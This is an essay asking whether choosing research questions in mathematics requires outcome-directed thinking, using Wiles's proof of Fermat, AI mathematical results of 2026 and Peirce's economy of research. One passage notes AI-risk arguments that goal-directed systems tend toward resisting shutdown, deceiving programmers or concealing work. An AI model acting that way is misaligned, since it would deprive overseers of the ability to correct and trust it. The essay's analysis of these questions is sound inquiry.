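# Does choosing which mathematical questions to pursue show outcome-directed thinking?

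## What is decided when someone chooses a mathematical question?

Mathematicians choosing problems decide which question to take up, when to drop a line of attack, and which results would matter if someone proved them. They have little to go on, because a question may take years of work before anyone learns whether it has a reachable answer, and the value of an answer often becomes clear only from what other people later do with it. Problem choice therefore looks like a clear case of thinking about the future, but it may also be largely trained intuition, like an experienced editor's ability to tell within a page that a manuscript is good.

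The difference has begun to matter because language models (programs trained to predict text, which can write prose, proofs and code) gained the ability to do mathematical research in 2026, according to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026). If such a system also chose its own questions well, some people would take that as a sign that it has goals.

### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

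Andrew Wiles made all three decisions in the course of proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and he has talked about each. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it around 1637 in the margin of a book but left no proof. Wiles came across it at ten and tried to prove it as a teenager. When he became a professional he put it aside because, he says in Plus Magazine's *Very old problem turns 30*, it "probably wouldn't generate any results". He told NOVA in *Solving Fermat* that the available techniques were 130 years old and that a person could spend years getting nowhere.

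A link to another problem, the modularity conjecture, changed Wiles's mind. A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe or suspect is true but have not proved. This one says that every elliptic curve, an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b with rational a and b, is modular, meaning roughly that certain highly symmetric functions describe it. In 1985 Gerhard Frey took a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, and built from it the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), whose properties were so odd that it seemed it could not be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre made the idea precise, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. A proof of the modularity conjecture would now also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles recounts in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995) that he started work at once.

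Some of Wiles's reasons concern what his work could lead to. In Raussen's *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (2016), he calls Fermat "very narrow", one equation whose solution might help with nothing else, whereas modularity was a roadblock in the middle of modern number theory. Partial results on modularity would be worth having even if he never found the full proof. In *Mathematicians*, Michael Freedman (2026) recalls giving graduate students similar advice, that if they worked on the central problem of a field, other people would have to absorb any progress they made.

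Other reasons for choosing a question do not sound like forecasts. Wiles was "electrified" when a friend mentioned Ribet's result, and he knew immediately that he would never let the problem go. In his NOVA interview, he advises others to pick a problem by how much they care about it. Ribet and Wiles's doctoral supervisor, John Coates, both thought the conjecture was out of reach, as they say in NOVA's *The Proof* (1997). David Hilbert, asked two generations earlier why he had never tried Fermat, answered that he would need three years of study first and hadn't "that much time to squander on a probable failure", in Simon Singh's version of the story (*Who is Andrew Wiles*). Hilbert weighed the years of study against the chance of success. Wiles may have made the same calculation and decided differently because he wanted the proof more, or he may have made no calculation.

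By 1991 Wiles had reduced the problem to finding an upper bound for the size of a certain algebraic object, a Selmer group. He was trying to do this with ideas from Iwasawa theory, his subject as a graduate student, and was stuck. In August he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach and, as he put it, "quickly became convinced that an extension of his method was more plausible". He decided to set the Iwasawa approach aside completely. In June 1993 he announced a proof in Cambridge, but that autumn it became clear that the part built on Flach's method had a gap. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor spent months trying to repair it, then tried a different argument, which reached an impasse at the end of August 1994. In September Wiles took one last look at Flach's method, and on the 19th he saw how to supply the piece that had been missing from the Iwasawa approach.

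Wiles's switch to Flach's method in 1991 was probably not a simple mistake. He noticed the special prime numbers that made his old approach work only in 1992, while he was extending Flach's method. He told Raussen that later mathematicians have made similar arguments work in every neighbouring case, and that the flawed argument fails only in the case he needed. His return to the old approach in 1994 is also hard to read as foresight. Earlier that year he had ignored Henri Darmon's encouragement to reconsider it. He had changed over to the special primes "almost unconsciously" in a lecture at Princeton, and the importance of that change became clear only in hindsight. When he went back to Flach's method in September, he was trying to find out exactly why it failed, and his discovery was unintended.

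What Wiles left unproved shows most clearly how he judged which results would matter. To derive Fermat's theorem from Ribet's, he needed modularity only for semistable curves, those whose conductor (a whole number that records the primes at which the curve degenerates) has no repeated prime factor, so he proved that case. Rubin and Silverberg (1994) described the Cambridge announcement as saying that "many" elliptic curves are modular, and sufficiently many to give Fermat. Wiles explains that he had at first hoped to work with the prime 2 because that would be enough for the curves Frey used. Peter Sarnak, a colleague at Princeton, says in NOVA's film that Fermat's theorem, if true, "doesn't imply anything profound", while a whole structure of further conjectures rested on modularity. Wiles proved as much of the modularity conjecture, which the field cared about, as he needed for Fermat,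 which he cared about, and noted that his method seemed well suited to the rest.

### Looking ahead, and taste

Outcome-directed cognition is thinking that selects what to do now by predicting what would follow and preferring some of those futures to others. Writers on AI risk call it consequentialist. The definition comes from Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work with much material on AI safety. A reasoner of this sort can forecast what each available option would lead to, it ranks the possible outcomes, and it takes the option whose forecast ranks highest. Since forecasts are usually uncertain, a ranking alone will not do, and the reasoner needs a number U(y) for how good each outcome y would be. The standard way to combine the two is to score each option x by

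V(x) = Σ P(y | x) · U(y),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and P(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and then to choose the x with the highest score.

Look-ahead means working out the right-hand side at the moment of choice. A value estimate is a number for how well things are expected to turn out from a given position. Look-ahead can produce this number, but a system that has seen enough similar positions and how they ended can also estimate it directly from the position's features. Taste is a quick judgement that a question or result is promising or important, made without working out its consequences. A policy is any mapping from situations to actions. It may compute look-ahead or only repeat what worked before.

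Wiles planned his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem several steps ahead. The theorem follows from the modularity of semistable elliptic curves, which followed from a bound on a Selmer group, which Flach's method might provide. Arbital calls this kind of reasoning, from the desired end back to the present, backward chaining. It is much less clear whether similar reasoning led him to want to prove the theorem in the first place.

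### The inference and its rival

The argument that leads from problem choice to goals is short.

1. Choosing mathematical questions well requires valuing future outcomes.
2. Some AI system chooses mathematical questions well.
3. So that system values future outcomes.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but each is open to doubt. In support of premise 1, mathematicians tend to value a question for what it leads to. Wiles told NOVA that a good problem is defined by the mathematics it generates. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, says in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that his colleagues tend to judge a solved problem by the questions that arise from it. If a question's worth lies in what it leads to, a person who chooses well must somehow be sensitive to where questions lead. Nate Soares, who writes on AI risk, has argued something similar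 about long tasks in general.

The rival explanation accepts all of that but denies that the sensitivity has to come from prediction. A mathematician, or a language model trained on the mathematical literature, has seen thousands of questions and some record of what became of them. Either could learn from these which features go with fruitfulness, and then pick fruitful questions on sight. Arbital's entry calls this general pattern pseudoconsequentialism. A program trained to play Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may only repeat moves that won before. Natural selection produced spider webs that catch prey, though it forecasts nothing. The difference shows when circumstances change, as when people started using birth control and our genes did not adjust. As long as the future resembles the past, though, learned taste and prediction would choose the same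 questions.

The two may be hard to separate in practice. The Arbital entry argues that an AI imitating a human consequentialist must represent consequentialism somewhere inside itself. A model that had really learned to choose as Wiles chose might therefore have learned his planning along with his preferences. The strength of this argument depends on how much Wiles planned, which his own account leaves open. Premise 2 also depends on what "well" means. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists solving problems, building theories, training successors and making things of lasting beauty among the goals of mathematics. He observes that these have historically advanced together, so that one could stand in for the others, but he expects heavy optimisation by AI to separate them. A system might then choose well by one measure and badly by another, and whether premise 2 was true would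 depend on the measure used.

### Why posed problems cannot settle it

A posed problem is one that someone else selected and stated before the solver starts. Other people had stated both Fermat's theorem and the modularity conjecture, but nobody assigned them to Wiles. He sees this difference in his own teaching, and told Raussen that if you hand doctoral students a problem and they solve it, "in some sense that hasn't given them terribly much", because the hard part of a career is finding the next problem.

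Tests of AI on research mathematics have mostly used problems that people had already posed. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions from their own unpublished research for people to try on AI systems. They divide research into selecting questions, developing theories and answering the selected questions, and they say that their test covers only the answering. Most of the ten were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works, and they note that picking out the right lemmas takes significant effort. The human contributors had put in that effort before any AI system saw the questions. A system that values futures could prove such a lemma, and so could one that has only learned taste, so a correct proof gives no reason to prefer either explanation and does not help establish premise 2. The same is true of the famous problems that AI companies claimed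 to have solved in 2026.

Long proofs complicate matters because they involve choices of their own. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days. Dozens of copies of the model used a graph of theorem statements to decide what to prove next, which may well have involved looking ahead. But an Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, had set the goal and occasionally told the copies what to prioritize, and they followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof. On Arbital's definition, a chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist within chess. Claude's work could at most show outcome-directed thinking of that narrow kind, aimed at a goal that a person had set. Whether choosing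 a worthwhile goal takes the same kind of thinking is a separate question.

The answer matters to people who worry about AI systems with goals because certain strategies tend to come with goals. On Arbital's account, strategies such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers arise from some degree of consequentialism together with some grasp of the relevant domain, since they help with almost any aim. Wiles is a harmless example, because he concealed his work to get the outcome he wanted, without having been taught to. He kept it secret for years because an audience would have broken his concentration, and when he needed a colleague to check the argument, he presented it as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves", as NOVA's film recounts.

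If premise 1 is true, a company that builds a machine able to choose its own research questions also builds one that values outcomes, whether or not it means to. If premise 1 is false, the machine might choose questions without valuing outcomes. Either way, we would still not know how dangerous the machine was. The outcomes it valued might be confined to mathematics, as a chess program's are confined to the board. A system that chose questions by taste alone could still be dangerous, because training that rewards results can instil a strategy such as concealment even in a system that never forecasts anything, if that strategy led to rewarded results during training.

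## Who chose the problems that AI systems have solved?

People chose nearly all of the well-known problems that AI systems solved in 2026, so those solutions test the systems' ability to solve problems but not to choose them. Research also involves smaller choices, such as which intermediate results to prove on the way to a larger proof and which finished proofs a company should publish. AI systems chose many of the intermediate results but very few of the proofs to publish.

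### The questions

The mathematicians behind First Proof, the February 2026 test, chose its ten questions and had already proved the answers. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda, one of the contributors, thinks deciding what to ask will remain the mathematician's job, because an AI has no desire to solve a problem and no opinion on whether the question makes sense. She bases this on her experience with human collaborators, whose points of view have sometimes changed the question. It is disputed whether a machine could choose questions without that desire.

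In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He left thousands of questions in more than a thousand papers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and worked out the most sensible version where Erdős had been ambiguous. AI companies saw that the collection could serve as a benchmark. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model, run on a set of Erdős problems, had disproved his conjecture about unit distances (OpenAI, 2026). The company wrote at the end of its announcement that people choose the problems that matter.

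The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August came from the same sort of evaluation, this time of an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as settling, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem, such as how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. In October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to another unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

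There is some record of why people chose the two most famous problems. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI pursued it because of a rival. On 31 August Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the words "Augustus Mirabilis", and people at OpenAI took him to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing to work, and a week later it announced a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The choice was made with its consequences in mind, but people at OpenAI made it, and their aims seem to have been largely commercial.

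Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis for himself, much as Wiles chose Fermat's Last Theorem. The hypothesis states that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points with real part 1/2. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had thought about the problem since childhood, and after graduating from Harvard in 2014 he told CNN Türk that his dream was to solve it. On 20 November 2026 he announced a proof he had found with Claude.

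### The steps

In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that someone trying to prove a theorem usually works at it for a while, realises that some intermediate fact would help, and then proves that fact or looks it up. Even finding the fact and realising that it could exist is, he says, "a very reasoning-intensive activity". He thinks tests of AI mostly miss this activity. A model that has memorised the literature already knows which intermediate facts exist, so it can skip reasoning that a person would have had to do.

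First Proof left AI systems little of the work of choosing problems, because it supplied the lemmas to be proved. In the organisers' own tests, public models correctly proved two of the ten lemmas, one of them Kolda's. Both systems she tried used a published technique that was not in her own solution, and neither cited it. Their answers were so alike that she became suspicious and tracked down the source herself.

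OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company estimates that at least five of its ten attempts are probably right, and withdraws its claim to a sixth. But its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. First Proof's rules forbid mathematical input from people. Suggesting which strategy to retry is a choice of steps, so the five proofs are not purely the model's work.

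The unit-distance disproof is better evidence. Write u(n) for the largest possible number of unit-distance pairs among n points. Erdős's construction starts from a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all of these at distance 1. Larger numbers with more such representations do better, and the best choice gives about

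n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi with a and b whole, and the sums of two squares come from the way these numbers factor into primes. The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. It uses tools from algebraic number theory (infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory) to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these tools well, but their connection to distances in the plane was a great surprise.

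The model therefore cannot have found this connection already made in the literature. If it had learned its taste there, that taste should have favored proving Erdős's conjecture, since most mathematicians believed it. But this doesn't show that the model looked ahead, because a system that can easily try many approaches to both a proof and a disproof may find the right step without having judged it promising.

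If OpenAI's account of its October release is right, the model chose nearly all the steps there as well. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. But OpenAI did not release the prompts, which could contain a good deal of mathematical direction. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-agent claims as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI also names exceptions to its standard procedure, including its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and its proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

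The Navier–Stokes result came from a large swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express, and people disagree about whose steps the agents followed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at NYU, described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the two had built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, but the company denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If he is right, people chose some of the important steps as well as the question.

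HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises Alpöge's four-page note, which gives dates for his work on the Riemann hypothesis. He began in earnest on 6 October, the day OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, and at first tried to apply existing methods. By 20 October he was trying various approaches, including one through the distribution of primes. The breakthrough came on 15 November from a combination of several techniques, and a day later the argument covered the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says that he set the direction and that Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing techniques into new arguments. Near the end, in his words, Claude "far outpaced" him, and he does not yet understand all the mathematics involved. He has not published his prompts or his computing budget, so others can say little more about who did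 what.

These cases are strong evidence that AI systems can choose good steps, but weak evidence about how they choose them. OpenAI's model found a route to the unit-distance result that experts had missed for 80 years, and Claude very probably did something similar with parts of the Riemann proof. In each case a person had set the theorem in advance, so a good step was one that led to it. The obvious way to find such a step is to work backward from the theorem, but a system could also recall what has helped with similar theorems, try a great many of those things, and end up with the same proof. OpenAI published an account of the model's thinking for each of its August results, but Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model wrote these accounts afterwards from reasoning traces that remain unpublished. As with Wiles's recollections,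 a later account of a discovery tends to make it look more planned than it was.

### Which results to publish

OpenAI called its August release "a selection of ten results" and did not publish how many problems the model had attempted. It put the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison takes this as the cost of each solution, but OpenAI's wording seems closer to a total. Either way, the figure excludes the cost of any attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

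Google DeepMind has published how many problems its systems attempted as well as how many they solved, and the figures show how much can be hidden when failed attempts are left out. Quanta reports that one DeepMind team ran its system on 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or nearly $12,000 at $300 an attempt. Another team tried 700 conjectures, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

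OpenAI's August release doesn't give the number of problems attempted, which matters even more for problem choice than for cost. A mathematician who solves all ten of the hard problems she takes up must be very good at judging what is within reach, whereas one who solves ten out of 4,000 has shown persistence. The release is compatible with either. The ten results could also give a false impression of taste. They range over geometry, coding theory, group theory and quantum complexity, and OpenAI says that all of them are of substantial interest to their fields. A mathematician who had picked those ten in advance would have excellent taste, but if OpenAI picked them from a much longer list of successes, they reflect the company's taste.

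The October release was more open on this point. The 372 families come to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, though this figure is rough because one family can hold several results. The model may also have solved more, since the company published only what it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Mathematicians could use that data to see whether the model fails on the problems they consider deep, or mostly on certain kinds of mathematics.

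One remedy is to fix the list of problems before any system tries them. Epoch AI did this in July 2026 with a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik judges how notable each one is. The lowest of the four tiers, "Moderately Interesting", requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. The highest, "Breakthrough", is for results that the median mathematician would want to hear about even outside their own area. When more than one tier seems plausible, the board errs on the low side, so that nobody has to downgrade a problem after a machine has solved it.

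Epoch also requires that a computer program be able to check any proposed answer. This favours questions that ask for a specific object, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch concedes that it excludes many important questions. Some of the problems may be unsolvable, because the program can check a proposed object but cannot confirm that none exists. Epoch roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of them are unsolvable. It runs each model four times on each problem and limits each run to a million tokens (word fragments) of output.

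Greg Burnham, an Epoch researcher, calls the benchmark's problem list a pre-registration, a term from experimental science for declaring what you will test before you see any results. This stops a company from showing only its successes. But people still choose every problem on the list, and they set the tiers by judging in advance which results would matter. The benchmark is a fairer test of solving problems than a company's own selection, but it doesn't test the ability to choose them.

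### Which of the proofs hold up?

A wrong proof is not even evidence about the choice of steps. By ordinary mathematical standards, the unit-distance disproof has the strongest support, because outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In that paper Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, says he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Bloom and three colleagues have since used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. For First Proof, we have OpenAI's own estimate of correctness, which draws on feedback from experts.

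The August results come with Lean certificates that leave no step unproved, according to Quartz (2026). At the time of release, the repository listed them as "agent-reviewed", which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) took to mean that peer review had not begun. Only 127 of the October results had Lean code when OpenAI released them, and the company warned that some of the others could contain errors. Its advisory group of mathematicians helped it decide how to release the work but has not endorsed the findings.

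OpenAI also wrote its Navier–Stokes solution in Lean. Much of the criticism of that result has been about credit and the company's aims. In an open letter, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks and might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. In effect, they were objecting to how the companies choose problems.

The Riemann proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, has had the most thorough machine checking. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's main library of formal mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified that both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis are correct. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through three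 further checkers. He also confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a program that assumed the Riemann hypothesis could also compile without errors. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The joint certificate does not extend to the generalized hypothesis, though Sutherland's checks covered some related statements. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, and that James Maynard, another Fields medallist, said no human yet fully understands the proof. Until someone does, it is hard to say what mathematics the proof will generate, which was Wiles's measure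 of a good problem.

### A question nobody assigned

The closest any model came to choosing its own question in 2026 was in August, by accident. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each did part of the work.

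Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it increased the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the line where the hypothesis puts them all. It raised the previous record of 41.6% to 67.2%, mainly by combining recent work by other mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Subagents then went through 54 papers to check that the result was new. Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper, and the result also has a Lean proof.

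Nobody had asked for a better bound, so the model had some part in choosing the target and in judging that the result was worth a paper. Its part in choosing the target was small, because number theorists had been improving the bound for decades and it is a natural fallback when an attack on the full hypothesis fails. Anthropic calls the result an unintended byproduct. The paper, which lists Claude as its author, credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, although most of his guidance was messages like "keep going".

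Those messages seem to have mattered, because Claude was at first sceptical that it could make progress. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. Quanta reports a similar pattern with Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems. The model made little headway when they told it that a problem was open, so they learned to make it believe that the problem was easier than it was. A mathematician choosing a question needs a sense of what is within reach, and in both cases the model's sense of this, probably learned from a record of human failures, was too pessimistic.

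The August result is therefore weak evidence of problem choice at the level of whole questions, and the other cases are no evidence at all. In his interview, before the benchmark was launched, Litt listed some signs of high-quality research that he had not yet seen from AI, including making an interesting new definition, asking a question, and discovering a new phenomenon, even if only as a conjecture. Some programs generate conjectures because people built them to. Claude would have shown the kind of sign Litt meant if it had given up on the Riemann hypothesis and come back with a new question that number theorists then wanted to work on, but it came back with a better answer to a question they already had.

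## Does choosing well require predicting what a result would lead to?

No AI system has clearly chosen its own research question well, so the case that choosing well requires prediction has to rest on theory, half of it from economics and half from people who write about AI risk. Both give good reasons to think that outcomes determine which choice is best, but these are not yet reasons to think the chooser must have those outcomes in mind.

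### Peirce's rule

In 1879, the United States Coast Survey published "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked there. Peirce wanted to know how a researcher with a fixed amount of money, time and energy could add the most to knowledge. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), economists had introduced marginal analysis, the study of what one more unit of something is worth, less than ten years before. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks one could call the note the first piece of modern scientific research in all of economics.

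In *Economy of Research*, Peirce advises in plain terms that a researcher begin with the study that yields the most for the resources it takes. Its returns will fall, because work on a question takes more resources and teaches less as it goes on. Once they have fallen to what a second study would yield at its start, the researcher should carry on both, at rates that keep their returns equal, until a third study becomes as good. His example of falling returns was chemistry, in which William Wollaston had made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, and a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer match them.

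The 1879 note puts this into symbols. Peirce measured ignorance of a quantity by its probable error r, the size of error that an estimate has an even chance of exceeding. Let U be the value of reducing r by one small unit, and V the cost of raising the precision, 1/r, by one small unit. Peirce called the value gained per unit of cost the "economic urgency" of a question. Since a small change dr in the error changes the precision by dr/r², the urgency is

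r² · U / V.

From the theory of errors he argued that U = h·r/√(a + r²), where h reflects how much the answer matters and a covers the uncertainty that would remain even if r were zero. He took the cost V to be k/r, where k reflects how expensive the investigation is. Putting these in gives

urgency = (h/k) · r⁴/√(a + r²).

Doubling a question's importance doubles its urgency, while doubling our ignorance of it multiplies its urgency by between 8 and 16, depending on the size of a. Suppose two questions differ only in their probable errors, which are 4 and 2, and that a is negligible. Their urgencies are in the ratio 64 to 8, so the researcher should work only on the first until its error also falls to 2, and then divide her time equally between them.

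Peirce tried the theory on a reversible pendulum, an instrument for measuring gravity that can hang from either end. An observer has a fixed time to divide between swinging it with the heavy end down and with the heavy end up. Peirce found that, if certain disturbances are absent, the time spent in each position should be proportional to the distance between the support and the centre of mass in that position. So if that distance is three times as great with the heavy end down, the observer should spend three quarters of the time that way.

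A conjecture has no probable error, although Peirce thought that research without numbers involves something analogous. *On “The Economy of Research”* (2018) describes his position that working scientists have to estimate the expected benefits of a line of research and compare them with its expected costs. This comparison carries over to mathematics, where the simplest estimate of a question's expected benefit is the chance of solving it times the worth of the solution.

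### A short look at a long shot

Suppose a mathematician has time for a full attempt at only one of three questions, and each would take the same effort.

| Question | Chance of success | Worth if solved | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 |

On these figures she should choose B. Now give her the option of a short probe of C, perhaps a week spent checking whether the key idea survives in a simple case. The probe succeeds with chance 0.05, which raises C's chance to 0.2 and its expected return to 20. If the probe fails, C is hopeless and she turns to B, which still returns 2. Probing first therefore returns

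0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9,

and the probe pays if it costs less than 0.9 in the same units.

C is no easier with the probe, since its chance of success is still 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The probe only helps her decide whether C is worth trying. The whole average gain, 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, comes from the one time in twenty when she switches from a return of 2 to a return of 20.

She can't see this from the table. C looks worse than B, and a week of probing wouldn't prove a theorem. To see that the week is worthwhile, she has to look two steps ahead, working out what she would do after each result and what she would gain by doing it.

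She would also pass over the probe if she applied Peirce's rule only to the next week. Always taking the best next step gives the best total only when every question yields less and less as work goes on, but C yields nothing at first and then perhaps a great deal. Peirce knew about such cases. When he later wrote about which hypotheses to test first, he counted a test's effect on other projects separately from its cost and its own value. He recommended some low-cost tests of unlikely hypotheses because ruling them out makes way for other work, and he thought the people who deciphered cuneiform had gained a lot this way.

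But the mathematician might also probe C because her supervisor once told her always to try the long shot briefly first. She would get the same 2.9 without the arithmetic. Her rule of thumb gives the same result here as looking ahead, so someone who saw only this choice could not tell which she had used.

The difference appears when the numbers change. Let q be the chance that the probe succeeds, and keep C's overall chance at 0.01, so that a success raises it to 0.01/q. When q is below one half, the gain from the probe is 1 − 2q, which is 0.9 in the original case and 0.2 when q is 0.4. When q is one half or more, the gain is zero, because even an encouraging result leaves C no better than B. Someone who follows the rule of thumb will keep probing even when success is so likely that it gives little evidence for C.

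Or suppose she learns that B is worth 125 and not 10. Its expected return is now 25, more than C would offer even after a successful probe. If she looks ahead she will skip the probe at once, but if she follows the rule she will probe anyway, until experience teaches her otherwise. (This is the idea behind a devaluation test, in which an experimenter changes the worth of an outcome to see whether the choice changes without retraining.)

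### Where the worth comes from

The example took the worths 1, 10 and 100 as given. If a result's worth lies partly in what people later do with it, even assigning those numbers takes some kind of forecast. Peirce thought that knowledge which leads to other knowledge is more valuable in proportion to the trouble it saves. Similarly, in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao describes many kinds of good mathematics and values results partly for the further mathematics that grows out of them.

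Tao's case study in that essay is Szemerédi's theorem that any set containing a fixed positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured it in 1936 and Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975, according to *The Mathematics of Endre Szemerédi*. His proof relied on an auxiliary result, the regularity lemma, by which one can, roughly speaking, divide any very large network into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random.

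In *A quantitative ergodic theory proof of Szemerédi's theorem*, Tao blames the lemma, along with an older theorem, for the proof's poor estimate of how far along the number line one must go before a sequence of a given length has to appear. Even so, he notes, the lemma has found many other applications.

The history supports part of the first premise, that choosing questions well requires valuing future outcomes. Anyone who rated the 1936 conjecture by its statement alone would have rated it too low. But Erdős and Turán can hardly have foreseen the regularity lemma. At most, they could have predicted from earlier problems that hard problems of this sort tend to lead people to invent something. A mathematician could hold that generalisation as a forecast or simply feel drawn to such problems.

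Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he said that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. He also said that the insights from failed attempts and partial progress can be more valuable than the solution, and that automated tools that reach a solution too quickly may keep people from exploring other approaches. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told the newspaper that a result also gives other researchers intuition, techniques and new perspectives.

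On this view, failed attempts should not have zero value in the table. If failed attempts at C left techniques worth 1.5 on average, and failed attempts at B left nothing, C's expected return would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, which is higher than B's even without a probe.

On Tao's view, the worth of a question also depends on who answers it and how. If a machine proved C in a few hours and left nothing that people could learn from, C would be worth less than 100. Someone who rated questions by how past solutions turned out would miss this, because nearly all past solutions came from people who had spent a long time exploring. I think this is the best reason to expect that choosing well now requires prediction, since a mathematician's taste comes from a record that no longer resembles her situation.

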